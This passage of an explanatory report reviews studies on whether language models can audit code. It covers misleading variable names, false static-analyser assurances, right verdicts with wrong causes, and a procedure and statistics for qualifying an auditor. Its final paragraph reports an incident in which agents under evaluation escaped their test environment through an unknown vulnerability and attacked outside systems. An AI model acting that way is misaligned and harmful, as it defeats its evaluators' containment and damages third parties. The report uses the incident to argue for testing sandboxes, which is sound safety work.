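|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% |

DeepSeek-Qwen 32B applied the rules almost perfectly to symbols it had no prior associations with, but scored 22 points lower when familiar symbols were given the wrong meanings. Ministral 3 14B did much the same. Prior associations with the familiar symbols can explain this drop, but difficulty with formal rules cannot, since the rules were equally formal in both conditions.

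The habit may be narrower than it appears from the totals. Swapping the meanings particularly lowered accuracy on programs with division-by-zero errors, which made up a sixth of the test. A model that got all of these wrong and did as well as before on the rest would lose nearly 17 points. So these models may have followed most of the new rules and made mistakes mainly where multiplication and division were swapped.

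Newer models seem to do much better with unfamiliar rules. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, on two invented languages. Both used unfamiliar symbols for standard operations, and one also inverted conditions, so that a loop continued while its condition was false. Even Qwen3.8-27B, which did worst on the study's main task, correctly predicted the outputs of both programs in more than 90 per cent of the pairs it was given. The programs differ from those of Thimmaiah and colleagues, so the scores do not measure progress directly, but the failures from 2025 may no longer apply to the best current systems.

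The tests with invented languages did not cover renaming, and the renaming studies did not include these models, so it is unknown how much a false name would mislead GPT-6.1-Sol. Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect score after renaming suggests that the effect can become very small on short functions, at least when the new names are irrelevant rather than chosen to deceive, as they would be if someone wanted to hide a flaw from a security review.

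### Whether the two abilities go together

Name recovery would be a convenient substitute for output prediction if models that did well on one also did well on the other. None of these studies tested the same models on both tasks and correlated the scores. The available evidence is indirect, and the most direct part comes from training.

Roziere and colleagues trained models to recover names, a method they called DOBF. These models did better than earlier ones at finding code to match a description and at translating between programming languages. ObscuraCoder, a family of models from 2025 with up to 2.8 billion parameters, extended this approach by including tens of millions of pairs of original and obfuscated code in its training data. It did better than models trained the ordinary way or with DOBF on several tests of understanding and writing code.

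Practice at recovering names therefore teaches a model something it can use on other tasks, but it is less certain what that is. Matching code to a description rewards a model for connecting code with words, as naming does, so improvement on that task is weak evidence that the model understands what programs do. Improvement in translation is better evidence, because the translated program has to do what the original did. Even so, a training method can improve two abilities without making one a reliable measure of the other.

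Training on code without informative names can also make a model slightly worse at using accurate names. Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5, a small model, to summarise code in which placeholders had replaced the names. Its score rose from 11.69 to 14.95 on code with false names but fell from 22.64 to 20.85 on code with the original names.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model works better on obfuscated code if it restores the code first. Most models did not. GPT-4.1 passed 90.0 per cent of the translation tests when it worked directly on obfuscated code and 86.8 per cent when it restored the code first. Restoration fixed 69.8 per cent of the translations that obfuscation had broken, but it also broke 8.4 per cent of the far larger number that had succeeded. GPT-4.1 evidently didn't need good names to preserve a program's behaviour, and producing them gave it another chance to make a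 mistake.

A model can do well on one task and poorly on another that seems to require the same understanding. Wang and colleagues showed models pairs of programs that always behaved identically and asked whether the two programs were equivalent. Every model was right on at least 66 per cent of the tasks, though answering "equivalent" every time would have been right on all of them. They then asked for a proof that a computer could check. Without feedback, the share of acceptable proofs ranged from 36 to 94 per cent across the models, and Qwen3.8-27B produced the fewest despite its accuracy at predicting outputs.

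The programs in one pair both computed part of an image of the Mandelbrot set but reset two variables to zero at different points. Opus-5.5 correctly judged them equivalent, but wrongly claimed in its explanation that the two variables always had the same values in both programs at the start of the outer loop. In one run they were 0 and 0 in the first program and 5 and 0 in the second. When it had to write a checkable proof, Opus-5.5 replaced the false claim with three separate cases and completed the argument after two rounds of revision. If a model's performance on output prediction and proof can differ this much, there is little reason to assume that a model that predicts outputs well will always name variables well.

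Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so their scores on any two coding tasks will probably correlate, whether or not the tasks draw on the same ability. A direct study would therefore be more informative if it compared answers within a single model. The eight versions of `f` suit this well because they are almost equally long and equally hard to read. For each version, the experimenter could ask for the name of `VAR_1` in one conversation and for the output on the list 3, 7, 5 in another.

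Suppose that, over 100 such versions of different functions, a model chooses the right name 80 times and predicts the right output 70 times. If the two were independent, both answers would be right about 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 times. If both are right 68 times, close to the maximum of 70, the model is probably using much the same information for both. If both are right only about 56 times, the model is choosing names using something other than the computation that gives it the output. A model that gets everything right would show no correlation, so testing the strongest models would require functions harder than `f`.

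## Judging whether a model can be trusted to audit code

Programmers name a variable for what they intend it to hold, but a security audit has to establish what it actually holds. In working code the two agree, so a model that has learned to infer the programmer's intention can both recover the name and correctly identify what the variable holds. The two differ where the code has a fault, which is where an audit matters most.

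Suppose that only the person who created a document may delete it, and a programmer writes this check:

```python
def may_delete(user, doc):
    is_owner = user.id != doc.created_by
    return is_owner
```

She meant to write `==`. With `!=`, `is_owner` is true for everyone except the owner, so user 4 cannot delete a document they created, but user 9 can.

A recovery test gives the model `VAR_2 = VAR_0.id != VAR_1.created_by`, followed by `return VAR_2`. The original name of `VAR_2` is `is_owner`, so a model that overlooks the `!` gets full marks. A model that reads the operator correctly might answer `is_other_user`, which scores 0 on exact match and 0.4 on word overlap. But an auditor has to report that the variable is false for the owner and true for everyone else.

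A model that answers `is_owner` may have noticed the bug and still given the intended name, as with the edited `get_min`. A recovery test records only the name, so a model that found the bug can give the same answer as one that missed it.

Faults are also too rare to affect the average score much. If 10 of 1,000 test variables have a fault like this one, a model that names all ten for their apparent purpose can score up to one percentage point higher than a model that names them for what they actually do, even though it would be the worse auditor.

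The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports a similar fault in an education app built on Lovable, a platform that generates software with AI. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined the app in February 2026. It gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users, exposing 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. In TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, Khan summarises this logic as "if you're a logged-in user, deny access". Lovable replied that every project comes with a free security scan before publication, and that developers decide whether to act on the results.

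### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

To fix a vulnerability, a developer needs to know what causes it. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested whether models that reach the right verdict also identify the right cause. For each of 114 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, they gave ten models the vulnerable code and the repaired code separately, along with related code from the same project. Each model had to decide whether the code was vulnerable and state the root cause. GPT-5 then compared the stated cause with one that human experts had confirmed. The researchers checked 400 of these comparisons and found that GPT-5 was wrong in 9 per cent of the cases it judged to be mismatches and 1.5 per cent of those it judged to be matches.

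The models gave a wrong explanation for 725 of their 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3 per cent). The figure was 34.6 per cent when they received only the code, and 26.1 per cent when the prompt also named the type of flaw to look for. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a C function as vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`, so a developer who followed its report would have repaired the wrong line. The actual flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice.

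Luck probably explains many of the cases where a model gave the right verdict but the wrong cause, since a lucky guess rarely comes with the right explanation. The ten models were right on 52.5 per cent of all samples, and guessing would have scored 50 per cent because half the samples were vulnerable. A correct verdict from these models was therefore poor evidence that they had understood the flaw. Even the best models judged and explained both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly in fewer than 30 per cent of pairs.

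Lu and colleagues then tested whether correct explanations survive meaning-preserving edits. They chose 100 small programs from a public test collection, 20 for each of five types of flaw, and removed comments and names that gave the answer away. They then applied edits such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, without changing the flawed lines. Every edited program had to compile, and two people checked that its meaning had not changed. They scored the models with an F1 that counted a vulnerability as found only if the model also gave the right cause.

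Averaged over the ten models, this score fell from 53.5 to 26.8 out of 100. When the prompt named the type of flaw, it fell from 62.0 to 47.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69 to 23 without that hint and from 96 to 80 with it. The study combined 26 kinds of edit, so the drop can't be attributed to names alone. Some models may also have remembered the original programs. Whatever the cause, much of the original performance depended on something other than the flaw.

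Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on 64 pairs of functions, where the vulnerable version used memory after releasing it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were each right 59 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol called both versions vulnerable in 33 per cent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability, in 44 per cent of its answers, and 61 per cent of those citations were wrong.

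One of their examples resembles the problem with `is_owner`. A comment implied that a function called `cache_remove` deleted a cache entry, when it only removed the entry from an index. The model relied on the comment and concluded that the program had freed the memory at that point. The program did free the memory and then use it, but only later in the code. The model's verdict was correct, but its explanation described a fault that did not exist.

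Hu and colleagues also had six models set out their reasoning in a fixed format that software could check against the code. The reasoning contained errors about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was wrong. Some of these errors may be clerical, such as leaving a variable out of the record, which weakens this as evidence of faulty reasoning. It is more telling that all six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, while only 37 vulnerable functions were missed by all six. The models seem to have flagged code because it looked dangerous, whether or not it was.

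### Trusting a tool that reports no problem

Auditors often work with the output of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured what happens when the analyser is wrong. They collected 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions and ran 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations, changing the accompanying notes but not the code. Some notes were true, while others stated that a vulnerable function contained a check it lacked (false assurances) or that a repaired function lacked a check it contained (false alarms). A reader could disprove the false notes by reading the function.

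The table gives results for the first four configurations. "Found" is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, and "cleared" is the share of repaired functions that it called safe.

| Model | Found, true notes | Found, false assurance | Cleared, true notes | Cleared, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek flash, no reasoning | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
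| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus, no reasoning | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False alarms did no harm and sometimes helped, apparently because they made the model look for the missing check and find it. False assurances lowered detection for two of the four models, although the drop for V4 Pro was measured on only 29 functions. The other two flagged most functions regardless of the notes, so false assurances could do little to change their verdicts.

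To allow for such habits, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models and found an average asymmetry of +0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). The share of vulnerabilities found by GLM-5.2 and by Kimi K3 was 19 points lower with false assurances than with true notes.

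Models seem to miss false assurances more because they don't check them than because they can't. DeepSeek flash without reasoning disputed 80 per cent of false alarms in its answers but only 28 per cent of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. Giving the auditor the results of that separate check raised detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 per cent on new functions. For Qwen Plus, the gain was 6 points and could have been chance.

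A name like `is_owner` is also a kind of assurance, because it implies that the code has checked who owns the document. Liu and Gao did not vary names, so their figures don't measure this effect. But when Shen and colleagues asked models to choose between descriptions, the models followed false names even though the code contained enough evidence to choose correctly, and an auditor could easily make the same mistake.

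An early experiment by Liu and Gao also shows why predicting output correctly isn't enough to show that a model can audit code. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek flash predicted the output of 98 per cent of the short Python programs in one benchmark and all of those in another. Yet when it was given 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version, it judged both versions correctly in only 10 pairs. These functions may simply have been harder than the Python programs. But when Liu and Gao read the answers, they found that the model's statements about individual lines were almost always right, and that its mistakes came from leaving things out and misjudging what mattered.

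### What confirmed findings leave out

In all these studies, the model had to judge code that it could only read. Agents that can search a whole project and test suspected flaws now do far better. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence published up to November 2026. Independent firms had confirmed 90.6 per cent of the 1,752 Claude Mythos Preview findings they assessed, some of them in code that experts had examined for years. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, 94.5 per cent of reports on one production codebase were correct.

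These percentages measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, rather than recall, the share of real flaws that the auditor reports. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because people can check every report, whereas nobody knows what an auditor missed in real software. Zorz (2026) writes in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that GitHub Security Lab has a researcher check every report from its AI audits. This removes wrong reports but doesn't find flaws that the audits missed.

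Comparing several auditors can reveal some of the flaws that each one misses. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one. The models therefore found an average of about 48 issues each, or 39 per cent of the 121. Two runs of the same model might also have differed, and Echo has not named the projects. Still, if most of the 121 issues are genuine, the models missed on average more than half of what the three found together, and there may be others that none of them found.

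### A procedure for qualifying an auditor

Recall can be measured only on code whose faults are known, so evaluators usually plant them. Each test case needs a short function and a written requirement, such as "The person who created a document may delete it, and nobody else may." Without the requirement, there may be no fault to find. For example, the condition `user.id != doc.created_by` would be wrong as a check for who may delete a document, but correct in a function that decides whom to notify when the creator changes it.

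1. Write a sound and a faulty version that differ as little as possible, here by `==` and `!=`. Run both on inputs that cover the requirement, to confirm that only the faulty one fails.
2. Make three copies of each version, which differ only in the variable's name: the original `is_owner`, the neutral `VAR_2` and the conflicting `is_other_user`. In a longer function, rename all the local variables. Shen and colleagues made sure that only names had changed by comparing the programs' syntax trees, and excluded cases where a name can affect behaviour.
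3. Ask what the variable holds for a stated input. For user 4 and a document that user 4 created, the answer is true in the sound version and false in the faulty one, whatever the variable's name. Repeat the question for user 9, so that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. Run the code to get the correct values.
4. In a new conversation, state the requirement and ask whether the function meets it. If the model answers no, ask for an input on which the function fails, and run the function on that input.

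In the faulty version, the original name is misleading and `is_other_user` is accurate, so the faulty version with its original name is the closest to a real audit. A model that passes only when the name is neutral or accurate should not be trusted to audit code.

| Failure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong value in the sound version with `is_owner` | The model can't reliably follow code of this kind, even with an accurate name |
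| Right value with an accurate name, wrong value with `VAR_2` | The model got the value at least partly from the name |
| Right value with `VAR_2`, wrong value with a misleading name | The model can work out the value but lets the name override it |
| Right values, but no fault reported in the faulty version | The model can follow the code but does not connect it with the requirement |
| A fault reported in both versions | The model reacts to how the code looks |
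| The faulty version rejected, but with an input on which it works correctly | The verdict is right and the explanation is wrong |

A single failure may be chance, so these interpretations apply to patterns over many cases. When deciding whether to trust the auditor, it is simplest to count a case as passed only if the auditor answers every question about all six copies correctly.

Reporting the results for sound and faulty versions separately also helps, because an auditor that rejects every function would find every planted fault without being able to tell sound code from faulty code.

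### How many cases are enough

Suppose a model fails a proportion p of cases of a certain kind. The chance that it passes n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 cases and a failure rate of 3 per cent, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. A clean result on 100 cases therefore rules out failure rates above about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. The general formula for this limit is

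p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent cases, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 100 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.0 to 4.7 per cent. Even no failures in 300 cases is compatible with missing 10 faults in every 1,000. That rate may be acceptable for a first pass over the code, but not for the only check on who can delete patient records.

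The cases have to be independent. Fifty functions with six copies each give 300 sets of answers but only 50 independent cases, because a model that misreads one copy will probably misread others. With 50 cases, the limit is 5.8 per cent. Asking the same question several times or swapping new nouns into one template doesn't add independent cases either.

The limit applies only to code like the code in the test. A test on short Python access checks, for example, gives little evidence about memory errors in C or faults spread over several files. Even within one language, the planted faults may be easier to find than those programmers make by accident. The limit also doesn't hold if someone has chosen the code because the model gets it wrong.

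The experimenter must also settle on the model, prompt and tools before the final test, because choosing the best of several prompts on the test cases makes the chosen prompt look better than it is. Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting the analyser's notes. The best one, which recast assurances as claims to verify, raised detection under false assurances by 18 points on 83 functions, with a corrected p-value of 0.001. On 66 new functions, the gain was 8 points and not statistically significant. A new version of the model also needs a new test, preferably on unpublished functions.

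### When the auditor can reason at length or run code

Long reasoning should help with the questions about values, since it lets a model trace the code step by step, but it helps less clearly with verdicts. Without reasoning or notes, DeepSeek flash found 45 per cent of the vulnerable functions in Liu and Gao's main sample and wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of the repaired ones. With reasoning, it found 78 per cent of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36 per cent of the repaired ones. It flagged more functions of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart. Liu and Gao had set reasoning to low effort because, at the default setting, the model often used up its limit of 32,000 tokens before reaching a verdict. A stronger model with more tokens for reasoning might do better, so the qualification test should use the same settings as the real audit.

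Access to more of the project may matter as much as the length of the reasoning. In an exploratory test by Lu and colleagues, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which fetched more code themselves, had reasoning F1 scores of 78.5 and 81.4.

Letting the auditor run code changes the test more. An auditor that can call `may_delete` for user 4 no longer has to predict the answer, and a misleading name can't change the result. The questions about values become almost trivial, but they are still worth asking without tools if the auditor will also have to review code it can't run. With tools, the useful question is whether the auditor finds the fault by itself, which depends on the inputs it tries.

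For the inverted comparison, any user and document will do. But suppose the programmer had written:

```python
is_owner = user.id == doc.created_by or doc.created_by is None
```

The function lets anyone delete a document that has no recorded creator, and documents from an old system may have none. An auditor that tried only users 4 and 9 on a document that user 4 created would find nothing wrong, because the function gives the right answer for both. To think of testing a document without a creator, the auditor has to read the condition and see why that case matters. The test set should include faults like this one, and the experimenter should record which inputs the auditor ran.

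A successful demonstration is much stronger evidence than an explanation. In Echo's test, the models rated 55 findings high or critical, and automated testing confirmed 31 of them at high severity. But running code can't establish what the programmer intended. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical and Mythos 5.1 rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol treated the same behaviour as documented and therefore not a vulnerability. Testing led to a rating of low. An auditor that can run `may_delete` will learn that the owner can't delete the document, but it still needs the requirement to know that this is wrong.

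An auditor that runs code also needs a secure environment. Lbath and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, then attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Evaluators should therefore test what the environment allows an auditor to do, as well as what the auditor finds.
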